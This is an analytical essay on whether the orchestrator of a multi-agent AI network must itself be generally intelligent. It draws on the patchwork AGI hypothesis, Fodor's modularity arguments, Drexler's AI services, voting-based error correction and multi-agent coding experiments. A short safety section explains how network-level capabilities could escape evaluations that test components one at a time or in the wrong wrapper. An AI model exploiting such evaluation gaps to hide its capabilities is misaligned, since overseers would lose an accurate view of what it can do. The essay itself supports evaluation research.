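# Must the Orchestrator of an Agent Network Be Generally Intelligent?

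## What an orchestrator does and why its intelligence is in question

An agent network is a group of AI agents that exchange work or messages while carrying out tasks. Each agent is an AI model, usually a large language model, running in a loop in which it can use tools (a web search, a code interpreter, a file system) and act on the results. An agent that carries out work it has received or picked up is a worker. Many networks also have an orchestrator, which plans the work, assigns it and combines the results. The orchestrator is often an agent itself, but it can also be a few lines of ordinary code.

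*Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), a developer guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a typical case. When a programmer proposes a change to a body of code, the orchestrator sends one worker to look for security holes and others to check the change's test coverage, style and fit with the architecture, then merges their reports into a single review. Each worker has its own context window, the limited stretch of text that a model can take into account at once, and returns only its findings, which keeps the orchestrator's window free for the main task. But workers learn of each other's findings only through the orchestrator. If the security worker finds a flaw in the login code that bears on the architecture, the orchestrator must recognise the connection and pass the finding on.

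Some networks have no orchestrator. Anthropic also describes agents that coordinate through a shared store, such as a database or a document, which all of them can read and change. In a research team built this way, one agent might search academic papers and another patents, each using the other's findings as they appear.

### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can perform any task humans can routinely perform. Most methods for making AI safe assume that AGI would arrive as one powerful system. In the Google DeepMind paper *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) ask researchers to take seriously the possibility that AGI-level ability might instead first appear in a group of agents, none of which has it alone. They call such a group a patchwork AGI. Its agents would pass each task to whichever of them had the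 most skill or the right tools. If no agent was good enough, they would divide the task further, reframe it or work on it together.

Part of the case that a group of specialists can be generally intelligent rests on comparisons with human groups. A research institute tackles problems that no single scholar could, and a financial market brings together information that no single trader holds. But every scholar and trader is already generally intelligent, so these comparisons show only that a group of generalists can outdo its members.

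The economic argument is that a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models available, costs more than most routine work is worth, so businesses often choose something cheaper that is good enough. Tomašev and colleagues expect demand for cheaper options to produce a great many specialised agents, along with systems for directing work among them. They think specialists might still be slightly cheaper even if the price of frontier models fell sharply.

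Tomašev and colleagues cite an earlier version of this idea, K. Eric Drexler's 2019 argument that superintelligent capabilities are more likely to come from many task-bounded AI services working together than from one agent. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (September 2026), Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika again raised the prospect that AGI could arrive through societies of agents. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) instead treats large collectives as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence. This avoids the difficulty examined here because it presupposes that AGI already exists.

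Tomašev and colleagues illustrate the hypothesis with a financial analysis report that may be beyond any one agent. Agent A, the orchestrator, asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, analyses the trends in those figures against the market background. Agent A then turns the results into a coherent summary. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that the collective has a capability that none of its members has.

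Agent A assigns the work and writes the synthesis, the two steps that require knowing what a financial analysis is. Agents B, C and D contribute search, document parsing and code execution, which look much more like tools. The example is a thought experiment, so nobody measured what agent A could do alone with those three tools. If agent A were a current frontier model, it could quite possibly write the report by itself.

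### The six coordination jobs

Whether an orchestrator needs to be intelligent depends on what it does. It has six coordination jobs: splitting a task, routing the parts, briefing the workers, checking results, combining them, and deciding whether to re-plan or stop.

*Splitting* divides a task such as "analyse this company" into gathering documents, extracting figures and computing trends. A bad split can ruin the report before any worker starts, for instance by leaving out the company's debts. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) recommends dividing a task until somebody can verify the result of each part precisely. That rule works better for extracting net income from a filing than for judging the company's prospects.

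*Routing* means choosing a worker for each part. This is easy in the example because the three workers have clearly different tools, but it gets harder when a dozen workers overlap and differ mainly in price or reliability. *E³-Orch* (2026), a method for orchestration with reinforcement learning (training by reward), gives the orchestrator a profile of each available agent's capabilities, running cost and tools.

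*Briefing* means telling the worker what to do, with enough context to do it properly. Agent C needs to know which figures to extract, from which years, and whether to use the original or the restated accounts. More intelligence does not guarantee a better brief. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the idea of an authority gradient from aviation, where it means a gap in experience or rank wide enough to impede communication. They suggest that an AI agent may under-specify a request, much as an experienced person may when they assume knowledge that a junior lacks.

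*Checking* means finding out whether a result is right before anything else depends on it. The financial example has no checking step, so if agent C takes a figure from the wrong column, agent D computes a trend from it and agent A reports the trend. A network can have a separate agent check results, and Anthropic says this pairing of a generator with a verifier is one of the most widely deployed designs. It also warns that a verifier told only to see whether the output is good will approve whatever it receives. Someone must therefore give the verifier specific criteria, and writing them for open-ended work may take as much understanding as doing the work.

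*Combining* is agent A's summary. It can be mechanical, as when a program adds up numbers or pastes four reports into one file. In the financial report it is the hard part, because the market news and the revenue trend may point in different directions and the writer has to decide which matters more. There is some evidence that models also find combining the hardest job. *SwarmBench* (2026) tested language models as orchestrators, using another model to score them on decomposition (roughly, splitting), delegation (routing and briefing) and aggregation (combining). Aggregation scores were consistently the lowest, and weaker models tended to struggle there most. The scores rate the process, so they do not measure how much poor combining harms the finished work.

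The last job is *deciding whether to re-plan or stop*. If a filing turns out to be missing, agent A can send agent B back to look for it, drop that part of the analysis or give up. If everything has arrived, agent A has to recognise that the report is finished. In *E³-Orch*, the orchestrator ends each round by integrating the results and then either setting a new intermediate goal or returning a final answer.

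Zhang's (2026) survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, supports most of this list. An orchestration trace is a graph of a network's run that records which agent created which, what passed between them and where their results were combined. Zhang divides the decisions behind a trace into five: when to create a sub-agent, whom to delegate to, how to communicate, how to aggregate and when to stop. The first overlaps with splitting but also covers the choice not to delegate. The other four match routing, briefing, combining and stopping fairly closely. Zhang does not list checking as a separate decision. None of the 84 works Zhang had collected as of May 2026 explicitly trained the decision to stop. Their systems stopped when an outside signal confirmed the answer or when they reached a fixed limit on steps.

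One component need not do all six jobs. A program can route tasks while a model combines the results, and workers can check one another's work. An orchestrator may therefore need a good deal of intelligence for one job and very little for another.

### The objection

Tomašev and colleagues leave open how a network would become a patchwork AGI. Skills might accumulate gradually, or the change might be sudden if somebody introduced a smarter orchestration framework that was better at distributing tasks and finding the right tools for them. They also say a patchwork AGI might emerge without a central orchestrator, among agents that borrow skills through direct communication or buy them in a market, provided the agents can find one another.

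On the sudden route, the workers stay the same and the network becomes general when a new orchestrator arrives, so the orchestrator looks like the source of the generality. It may have brought the missing understanding with it, or it may only have let the network use skills that the workers already had and the old framework wasted. *Position: Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI* (2026) leaves a similar ambiguity. It traces the promise of agent systems to their ability to break tasks down adaptively and direct specialised agents, but it does not settle how capable the component that does this coordination must be.

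The objection is that planning, routing and integrating every kind of work may require understanding every kind of work. If so, a network of specialists is general only because a generalist runs it, using the specialists as tools.

An orchestrator may not need the skills of the agents it directs. Tomašev and colleagues, writing on delegation, point to a reinforcement learning design in which a "manager" learns to set goals for a "worker" without mastering the worker's individual actions. Human managers do this constantly. But a manager who cannot do the accounts still has to know that the report needs them, and the dispute is over whether an orchestrator must be generally intelligent to have that kind of knowledge.

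### Broad competence and AGI

In this dispute, "intelligent" can refer to either broad competence or AGI. Broad competence is useful ability across most kinds of task. AGI is more demanding because it requires a system to perform *any* task that humans routinely perform, including those at which current models are oddly bad.

Frontier models are broadly competent in the ordinary sense, but people disagree about whether any of them is an AGI. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man specified a definition or a test, and that researchers have no generally accepted test. The scores it collects are high but uneven, with 97.6% on the hardest tier of a research mathematics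 benchmark, 72.6% on a test of operating a computer and 41.4% on AutomationBench. One framework it lists, DeepMind's Levels of AGI, rates the breadth of a system's abilities separately from how well it performs, and this report needs the same distinction.

The consequences of the objection depend on how intelligent the orchestrator must be. If a network reaches AGI under an orchestrator that is broadly competent but falls short of AGI, no member has general intelligence alone, so the network is still a patchwork AGI, although it depends heavily on a single member. If only an AGI could do the coordinating, the orchestrator would be an AGI before the network was, and the patchwork hypothesis would be false.

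Tomašev and colleagues observe that the agents in a collective may be copies of one base model. Such workers are specialists because of their tools and instructions, but their underlying abilities may be as broad as the orchestrator's.

### Four kinds of coordinator

One way to find out how much intelligence coordination takes is to test how well networks perform with less intelligent coordinators. Four kinds of coordinator cover most of the range. The simplest is a program with fixed rules that sends every task through the same steps in the same order. The second is a market, which assigns tasks through prices and bids. In the Contract Net Protocol, which dates from 1980, one agent announces a task, others bid according to their capabilities, and the announcer picks the most suitable bidder. The third is a small model trained to coordinate workers much more capable than itself. The fourth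 is a frontier model, chosen for its general ability.

Weak coordination is coordination by rules, by prices or by a model much less capable than the workers. If it gives a network a wide range of abilities, that counts against the objection. However, whoever wrote the rules may have supplied the intelligence that the program lacks. A fixed pipeline for financial reports, for example, works because its designer knew what such a report requires.

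### Why the answer matters for safety

Developers mostly test AI systems one at a time. If a network can be general only when its orchestrator is broadly competent, this approach is workable, because an evaluator can find the orchestrator and test it to learn roughly how far the network's abilities could reach. If weak coordination is enough, every component might look narrow in its own test while the network could do almost anything, so evaluators would have to test the whole network. Tomašev and colleagues worry about this case because a patchwork AGI that formed spontaneously might go unrecognised for some time. Even if the orchestrator must be broadly competent, an evaluator who tested it in the wrong software wrapper could badly underestimate it. On ARC-AGI-3, a test in which agents explore unfamiliar environments and infer their goals, AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%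 with a standard wrapper and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests.

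## Turning the objection into claims that can be checked

Tomašev and colleagues raise a worry about people that closely resembles the objection. They note that a patchwork AGI might call on human workers for skills its agents lack, and grant that this arguably "trivializes the notion of patchwork AGI", because a collective that includes a human could easily reach general intelligence. They answer that if people do only narrow or physical tasks while the agents set the objectives and coordinate the work, the collective still counts as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense.

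The objection is that if having a person set the objectives and coordinate the agents would trivialise the notion, having a broadly competent AI do so should trivialise it too. The argument below is a reconstruction along those lines and does not come from any one critic of the patchwork hypothesis.

### The argument step by step

1. To do general work, a network needs something that can split, route and combine tasks of any kind.
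2. Splitting, routing and combining tasks of any kind takes broad competence.
3. So a network that does general work contains a broadly competent coordinator.
4. The network's generality is therefore really the coordinator's own, and the workers are its tools.

Premise 1 is open to question because, even if every task needs a coordinator, different tasks could have different ones. A network could have one coordinator for legal work, another for medicine and another for software, each useless outside its field. A defender of the premise would reply that something must still pass each new task to the right coordinator, and that whatever does so has to deal with every task.

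Premise 2 depends on how much a coordinator must understand. A hospital receptionist can send a patient with an appointment card to the right department without knowing any medicine. A triage nurse needs to know quite a lot to tell a heart attack from indigestion, and the doctor who plans the treatment needs to know more. Likewise, an orchestrator may need little competence to route clearly labelled tasks, a good deal to route tasks that aren't clearly labelled, and more still to split a task into parts.

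Step 4 does not follow from step 3. A film needs a director, but that doesn't mean the director could have played every part and written the score. A network might need a broadly competent orchestrator and still do things that the orchestrator could not do.

### Necessity, credit and timing

Someone who complains that a network is general only because a generalist runs it could be making any of three claims.

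| Claim | Content | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | No network is general unless its orchestrator is general. | A network passes a broad test although every component that coordinates it fails the same test. |
| Credit | A general network owes its generality to its orchestrator. | A network handles kinds of task that its orchestrator cannot handle alone with the same tools and budget. |
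| Timing | No network becomes general before some single model does. | A network passes a broad test at a date when no single model can pass it. |

If "general" sets the same bar in all three claims, the claims differ in strength. If the credit claim is true of every general network, then each of those networks has a general orchestrator, so the necessity claim is also true. If each of those orchestrators is a single model, no network can become general before a single model does, so the timing claim is true too. The reverse does not hold. Companies might build a general single model first simply because they spend most of their money on single models, so the timing claim could be true even if the necessity claim is false. A network that became general before any single model did would therefore refute all three claims, whereas a general network with a narrow orchestrator would refute the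 necessity and credit claims but leave the timing claim open.

These relations hold only if the claims all use the same standard for general intelligence. For example, the necessity claim could be true when the standard is broad competence, even though the timing claim is false when the standard is AGI.

A program that forwards every request to one frontier model has a narrow orchestrator and would pass a broad test, so it literally refutes the claim that the orchestrator must be generally intelligent. But it doesn't support the patchwork hypothesis, because the worker is as general as the network. A useful counterexample needs a narrow orchestrator, narrow workers, and rules that don't already contain the designer's plans.

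An unfair comparison could wrongly refute the credit claim. Tomašev and colleagues would count a network as a patchwork AGI if it routinely solved tasks, across enough cognitive domains, that no member could solve alone. The orchestrator is a member, so a network that met this criterion would refute the credit claim. But if the orchestrator were tested without the search tool, or with a tenth of the computing budget, the network's lead might reflect only its extra tools and budget.

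It may be hard to tell, even in retrospect, whether a patchwork AGI arrived before the first general model. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a patchwork AGI could emerge continuously, with no clear moment of arrival, which would leave no date to compare.

### Fodor's input problem

The philosopher Jerry Fodor made a very similar argument about the human mind in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000). He was disputing massive modularity, the thesis that the mind consists entirely of modules, or specialised mechanisms, even where it reasons and plans. Fodor had launched the modern debate about modules in 1983, but he confined them to perception and language. His standard example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal. The lines still look unequal after the viewer has measured them, because the visual system cannot use that knowledge. According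 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), Fodor thought that systems for forming beliefs could not be closed off from other knowledge in this way, since anything a person knows may bear on anything else.

Stephens (2008), in *How to Stop Thinking*, sets out Fodor's argument using a mind with only two modules. Module M1 switches on only for representations of type P1, and M2 only for type P2, so something must sort the representations into types before they reach the modules. If a single mechanism does the sorting, it handles both types and so is less specialised than M1 and M2. If two specialised sorters do it, something must direct each representation to the right sorter, and the same question arises about that mechanism. Fodor concluded that every module presupposes a mechanism less modular than itself, so the idea of a wholly modular mind is self-defeating.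 The only way he saw to avoid this was for the senses to be the least specialised mechanisms in the mind and do the first sorting. Stephens doubts that most supporters of modularity would accept that.

The argument carries over to agent networks, with workers in place of modules and a router in place of the sorter, but it doesn't fully support the objection. *Modularity in Cognition* (Barrett and Kurzban, 2006) discusses a version in which a system tells triangles from squares, so some part of it must accept both shapes. That part only needs to count corners. Accepting every kind of input requires much less than being competent at every kind of task. For example, a router that matches keywords can accept any request without understanding it. The regress therefore supports premise 1 but not premise 2.

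Fodor had a stronger point about inputs whose type is not obvious. The psychologists Cosmides and Tooby had proposed that people have a module for detecting cheats. Barrett and Kurzban describe one experiment in this line of research, in which people checked the rule that anyone who has worked for 15 years receives a pension. Those who took the worker's point of view looked for employers who withheld a pension, while those who took the employer's looked for staff who drew one they had not earned. Fodor asked how the mind recognises, before any such module starts, that it is dealing with a social exchange in which somebody could cheat. He thought this depended on subtle clues, and that picking them up took thinking. He pointed out that even language was a problem, because sound might identify speech but could not explain how people recognise writing or sign language.

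This part of Fodor's argument does support premise 2. A request to check whether a contract is fair could belong to law, accountancy or negotiation, and deciding which may require some knowledge of all three.

Collins (2005), in *On the input problem for massive modularity*, denies that a fully modular mind is incoherent in principle. He accepts that getting inputs to the right mechanism is a real empirical problem, but argues that it is "a problem for everyone". A single frontier model has a version of it, because it must recognise that a question about a contract is partly a question about tax before it can apply what it has learned about tax. So the difficulty of routing does not by itself favour one general model over a network.

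### Barrett's reply

The anthropologist H. Clark Barrett answered Fodor in *Enzymatic computation and cognitive modularity* (2005). He argued that Fodor had assumed information reaches each module along a fixed pipeline, so that something must sort it at the junction. Enzymes share a common pool of molecules without a sorter, because each binds only to molecules that fit its template. The enzyme alters the molecule and returns it to the pool, where a different enzyme may take it up. Barrett and Kurzban give the simpler example of eyes and ears. Both are exposed to light and sound, but eyes process only light and ears only sound, so nothing has to route the signals.

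In an agent network, the pool would be a shared store from which each worker took whatever matched its speciality. This removes the router, and the regress with it, but each worker must now recognise its own inputs. That is less than Fodor's sorter has to do, since a tax worker must recognise tax questions but need not know what the other questions are about. If the clues that a question is about tax are subtle, however, the worker must still be able to pick up on them. The pool also provides no way to resolve cases where two workers claim the same task or none does.

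Requests also differ from molecules. Barrett and Kurzban hold that modules select inputs by their formal properties, such as an if-then structure, and not by their meaning. But people mostly write to an agent network in ordinary language, so a question about debt can have the same form as a question about poetry. Hung (2014) makes a related argument against Barrett in *Why the Enzyme Model of Modularity Fails to Explain Higher Cognitive Processes*, accepting that the enzyme model allows modules to communicate but arguing that an account of higher thought must also explain sensitivity to what representations mean, which the model does not. Hung also thinks that the model avoids the regress only with serious drawbacks. Language models do respond to meaning, so a network of them largely avoids the objection about meaning. But it does so because every worker has a broad command of language, which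 is more generality than a defender of narrow specialists may want to assume.

### Planning and integration

Barrett's model explains routing better than it explains planning. Enzymes carry out long sequences of steps without a planner, since the product of one reaction can be the raw material of the next. Barrett notes that they can also attach molecular tags that regulate other enzymes. But natural selection set the order of those steps, much as a programmer sets the order of steps in a fixed pipeline. If a task arrives for which no sequence exists, the pool contains no representation of the goal, so nothing detects that a step is missing.

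Combining results raises what the philosopher Peter Carruthers calls the Domain Integration Problem. Planning and reasoning routinely produce thoughts that cross domains, so some mechanism must combine material from different domains, and that mechanism seems to be general. Carruthers, who defends massive modularity, suggests that the language system does this because it can put concepts from any domain into one format. Stephens agrees and concludes that a modular mind could reason about everything it knows without a central executive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats language as a possible solution but notes that other philosophers doubt it. Agents in a network already share a language, which helps them exchange results but doesn't combine those results. In the financial example, some agent still has to notice that the market news undermines the revenue trend.

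Barrett and Kurzban see no conflict between integration and specialisation. When people hear one speech sound while watching a speaker's mouth form a different one, they report hearing a third, so speech perception combines sight and hearing without being general. Barrett and Kurzban expect specialised mechanisms for reasoning and decision making to reconcile contradictory sources too. Their reply works well where evolution or a designer has fixed in advance which inputs matter. It is less convincing for the open-ended cases that troubled Fodor, who wrote that in principle "our botany constrains our astronomy", because nobody can list beforehand which botanical findings an astronomer will need.

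Psychologists have found that people's scores on high-level cognitive abilities correlate strongly across domains. A single general mechanism would explain this, but so would separate modules that share parts. Evidence for the credit claim is ambiguous in the same way. If a network improves at everything at once, the cause may be a better orchestrator or a better base model underneath all the workers.

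### Drexler's services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, brought a similar dispute to AI. He objected that studies of superintelligence had typically treated AI as a single rational agent, an abstraction that began as an idealised model of human decision makers. He proposed comprehensive AI services instead, a collection of task-bounded systems that Tomašev and colleagues cite as a precedent for patchwork AGI. In a 2018 EA Global talk, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, he described a service as doing roughly what somebody wants "in bounded time with bounded resources". He argued that research and development is itself a set of relatively narrow technical tasks, so services could automate the creation of further services and gradually come to cover nearly all human tasks.

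Coordination fits this scheme if each coordination job is also a bounded task. A splitting service would take a request and return a list of parts, and a checking service would take a result and some criteria and return a verdict. Neither would need lasting goals of its own. But this addresses a worry about agency, and premise 2 is about competence. A service that can split any request has limits on its time and resources but not on its subject matter.

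Drexler's essay *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025) describes generality across subject matter as a specialised role. He expects large models to become orchestrators that hold the context and do the high-level reasoning, while smaller models provide depth in particular fields. The orchestrator needs wisdom about what to ask, "not encyclopedic knowledge or omni-competence". Drexler thus accepts something close to the necessity claim, at least for broad understanding, but rejects the credit claim, because his orchestrator coordinates abilities that it does not contain. He later writes that a model specialised in orchestration could direct enormous AI resources while having "minimal capabilities" itself. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay, because a model that understands requests in every field well enough to know what to ask already has a considerable capability.

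Drexler's case for specialists is partly arithmetic. The computation needed for training grows with the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) multiplied by the amount of training text, and the best amount of text grows with the number of parameters. Training computation therefore rises roughly with the square of a model's size. The computation needed to train one model of 500 billion parameters could instead train 100 models of 50 billion or 10,000 models of 5 billion. Those collections have 10 and 100 times as many parameters in total, so Drexler infers that they could store 10 to 100 times as much information. This estimate is generous, because Drexler pictures knowledge as a compact general core surrounded by specialised fields, and each of the 10,000 small models would need its own copy of at least part of that core.

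Drexler's main example is Biomni, a biomedical system from Stanford in which a language model directs 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. He judges that its combined capabilities far exceed those of any part. That may well be true, but the language model is the component that reads a new research question and chooses which of the others to use. Biomni is therefore a plausible counterexample to the credit claim but not to the necessity claim.

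In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo doubted many of Drexler's conclusions. He agreed that services would become superhuman in many ways before any single AI did, but thought Drexler underestimated how far they would converge into something like a single goal-directed agent. If so, Drexler's account might describe the first stage of AI development but fit much less well by the time AI became truly dangerous.

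A different objection came from the success of large language models. OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report, and the models that followed were far broader than he had expected. A commenter on *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* argued that AI was heading towards one huge system that acts as a unified entity, and that GPT-4 was already more unified than Drexler's writing suggested. Drexler conceded in *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years* that the technology had diverged far from what he had anticipated, though he thought his abstract model still fitted well.

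The commenter's point supports the timing claim, at least if the bar is broad competence, because single models became useful across most kinds of task before anyone had built a similarly useful network of narrow models. It does not show that narrow models could never have reached that bar. In the 2025 essay, Drexler attributes their lag to practical obstacles. Good specialists require expertise found in hospitals, universities and engineering departments. AI companies had capital but little of that expertise, so building larger general models was easier. He expects this barrier to fall as AI systems take over more of the work of building and coordinating specialists.

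### A coordination layer as the missing ingredient

In *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Chang (2025) argues that language models provide a necessary store of learned patterns, and that the main obstacle to AGI is the lack of a layer to control how models use those patterns. The proposed layer has four levels. Semantic anchoring steers a model towards the patterns that suit the task. Trace-answer verification tests whether the model's written reasoning supports its answer. Persistence records commitments and contradictions so that the system can return to an earlier state. Governance coordinates several agents and determines when to assert, revise or refuse.

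In Chang's scheme, the language model already supplies the breadth, and the coordination layer makes its use of that breadth more reliable. The scheme therefore does not clearly support the objection, even though the coordinator completes the system. The verifier does not need the right answer. It checks whether the reasoning conflicts with the answer and, if so, makes the model try again.

Chang reports an experiment with 100 mathematics problems that came with false hints. GPT-3.5 never followed the hints, GPT-4o followed them 4.2% of the time and GPT-5.1 11.4%. With the coordination layer, GPT-5.1's rate fell to zero, and it still accepted 88% of valid hints. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because a single run through 100 problems cannot produce a rate of 11.4%, and Chang also gives 11.4% as the share of these failures in which the model's reasoning had reached the right answer.

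The paper also makes a prediction that bears on the timing claim. On a benchmark of causal reasoning, frontier models scored at least 96% for safety on questions about observed patterns. On counterfactual questions, about what would have happened if something had been different, GPT-4-Turbo scored 75% and the newer GPT-5.2 only 20%. Chang predicts that no model will narrow the gap between the two kinds of question to within 10 points through scaling or reasoning training alone, and accepts that a counterexample would falsify the paper's central claim. If the prediction holds, a coordinated system should reach general intelligence before any model does on its own, contrary to the timing claim. The necessity claim would survive, because the agents in Chang's system are all broad language models.

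Chang proposes separating the two explanations by holding the base model fixed and varying only the coordination stack. An improvement would show that coordination matters, but not how capable the coordinator has to be. The reported results include no comparison of weak and strong verifiers. Testing how capable the coordinator must be means varying its ability, starting with a program that has no intelligence.

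## Coordinating by fixed rules

A program with fixed rules, the simplest of the four kinds of coordinator, can hand out work, count votes, run a test or refuse a second claim on the same job without understanding the work. How much it can accomplish depends largely on how much thinking someone did before the program started.

### Blackboard systems

Barrett's pool of molecules had a counterpart in software decades before he described it. In the 1970s, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University wrote Hearsay-II, a speech recognition program whose specialist modules shared a store called the blackboard. One module proposed syllables from the sound, another proposed words from the syllables, and others tested which words could plausibly follow one another. A module became active when an entry it could use appeared on the blackboard, not when another module called it, and it posted its own guesses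 there for other modules to extend or reject.

The design still needed a controller. Because speech is ambiguous, many modules could act at any moment, mostly on guesses that would turn out to be wrong. The computer could not pursue every guess, so the researchers wrote a scheduler that rated each possible action and ran the most promising. They based the ratings on their own judgement about which evidence mattered in speech.

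A recent experiment with language models isolates one small part of that control. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, gave each of four agents a short arithmetic task and a scratchpad that looked private but was shared by all four. Two of the agents could each work out one number, and both had to report the product of the two numbers. No prompt mentioned other agents. When the instructions included the words "check your workspace again before submitting", agents running GPT-6 Astra read one another's entries in all 50 runs. Without those words, they did so in 1 run out of 50. A second version of the experiment, which a colleague built independently, gave the same two counts.

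All the agents had looked at the store at the start, when it was empty, but without the reminder they did not look again after their partner had written its half. Enzymes keep colliding with new molecules whatever happened earlier, but a language model agent opens a shared store only when something prompts it to. So if the orchestrator is removed, somebody has to write rules for when the agents look at the store.

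### A million moves without a mistake

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues pushed unintelligent coordination much further in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). Earlier researchers had found that language models of the time solved the puzzle reliably with five or six disks but failed almost completely with more, because one wrong move ruins everything after it.

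Meyerson and colleagues gave every move to a fresh agent. The agent received the rules, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position. A program then passed these to the next agent. All the agents ran on gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that does no extended reasoning before it answers. In preliminary tests, small models of this kind had made about as few errors per move as reasoning models and cost much less.

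For each move, the program asked several agents the same question and accepted an answer once it had three more votes than any other. It discarded any reply that broke the required format or exceeded 750 tokens (word fragments), since both were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. The network completed the puzzle without error.

The coordinating program did five of the six coordination jobs using very simple rules. It sent each move to a new agent, briefed the agent from a template, checked whether answers matched exactly, combined the results by passing the position along, and stopped at the last move. Meyerson and colleagues did the sixth job, splitting the task, by deciding that each move was one step. They also put the whole strategy in every prompt, which told the agent to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make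 the only legal move that does not involve it.

That procedure solves the puzzle for any even number of disks, and a few lines of ordinary code could follow it without a language model. Meyerson and colleagues supplied it to separate carrying out a plan from devising one. Their result is strong evidence that a simple program can keep a very long chain of unreliable steps on course. It doesn't show that such a program can coordinate a broad range of tasks, because the network can do only the one task its designers had already solved.

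### The arithmetic of voting

A short calculation shows why voting works so well here. Suppose that each vote is right with probability p and that all the wrong votes go to the same answer, which is the worst case because scattered wrong votes are easier to beat. Voting ends when one answer leads by k votes.

If the right answer wins after w wrong votes, it must have received w + k votes itself. Any particular sequence of such votes has probability pʷ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ʷ. Now reverse every vote in the sequence. The wrong answer wins by the same margin, and the probability is pʷ(1 − p)ʷ⁺ᵏ. Dividing the original probability by the reversed one gives (p / (1 − p))ᵏ, which does not depend on w. Every sequence that elects the right answer has a reversed partner that elects the wrong one, so the odds in favour of the right answer are (p / (1 − p))ᵏ to 1. Written as a probability, this is

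P = pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

A task of s steps succeeds only if every vote elects the right answer. This has probability Pˢ, where P is the probability that a single vote does so. For a model that is right 99% of the time, the odds that a vote elects the right answer are 99ᵏ to 1.

| Lead required (k) | Odds of the right decision at each step | Expected wrong decisions in a million steps | Chance of no wrong decision | Average votes per step |
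|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 99 to 1 | 10,000 | practically zero | 1.0 |
| 2 | 9,801 to 1 | 102 | practically zero | 2.0 |
| 3 | 970,299 to 1 | 1.03 | 36% | 3.1 |
| 4 | about 96 million to 1 | 0.01 | 99% | 4.1 |

One more vote per step raises the chance of a perfect run from about 36% to about 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only slightly more voting. In the actual experiment, about one in a thousand replies of normal length was wrong. At that rate, a required lead of 3 votes should be enough to complete the puzzle about 99.9% of the time.

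Voting lowers accuracy if a model is right less than half the time and its errors agree. With p at 40% and a lead of 3, the right answer wins only 23% of the time. The formula also assumes that votes are independent, but a question that reliably misleads the model will mislead every voter. Meyerson and colleagues checked for this by putting 10,000 randomly chosen moves to gpt-4.1-mini twice, and found no move that it got wrong both times. In the full run, however, the first two votes were both wrong more often than independent errors would produce. Discarding long and malformed replies removed much of this excess.

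Splitting the task into single moves matters as much as the voting. An agent that made 1,000 moves before each vote would rarely get all of them right, so the program would have to pay for many failed attempts. With 99% accuracy per move, the same formula gives a cost more than 10,000 times that of voting on every move.

Meyerson and colleagues also had some agents propose ways to break a multiplication into two simpler problems while others voted on the proposals, down to a fixed depth of five levels. With enough votes, gpt-4.1-mini multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers perfectly and pairs of six-digit numbers 95% of the time. So a fixed program can get a plan from small models instead of having one built in. But multiplication has well-known decompositions, so the experiment doesn't show whether voting would find a good way to divide a problem that nobody has divided before.

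### Checking can be easier than producing

Voting needs the right answer to be more common than any wrong one. A coordinator that can recognise a right answer needs much less from its workers. For example, finding the two prime factors of a very long number is hard, but anyone can check a proposed pair by multiplying them. Suppose a worker succeeds on only one attempt in ten. If its wrong attempts all give the same answer, a vote that requires a lead of 3 will pick the right answer about once in 730 votes. With a perfect check, the program can keep asking until an answer passes, and 44 independent attempts give a 99% chance of at least one success.

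A program that multiplies two numbers or runs a test can reject bad work on a task it could never do itself, which weakens the claim that coordinating a task takes the competence to do it. However, the gap between checking work and producing it is much narrower for open-ended judgements, such as one about a company's prospects. Even where a mechanical check is possible, somebody has to build it, and a faulty check will let bad work through.

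### Sixteen agents and a folder of lock files

In February 2026, Carlini described a much harder test in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6, then a new frontier model, write a C compiler, which translates source code in the C programming language into instructions that a processor can run. The compiler was meant to be able to build the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.

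There was no orchestrator. Each agent ran in a loop that started a new session whenever the last one ended, and worked on its own copy of the code. To claim a task, an agent wrote a text file with the task's name into a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version control system, Git, rejected the later claim and that agent had to choose another. When an agent finished, it merged the others' changes into its copy, uploaded the result and deleted the text file. Carlini let the agents choose their own tasks, and they most often took the "next most obvious" problem.

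The agents wrote 100,000 lines of code over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. Carlini reports that the compiler passes 99% of the tests in most standard suites and can build a working Linux kernel for three processor families.

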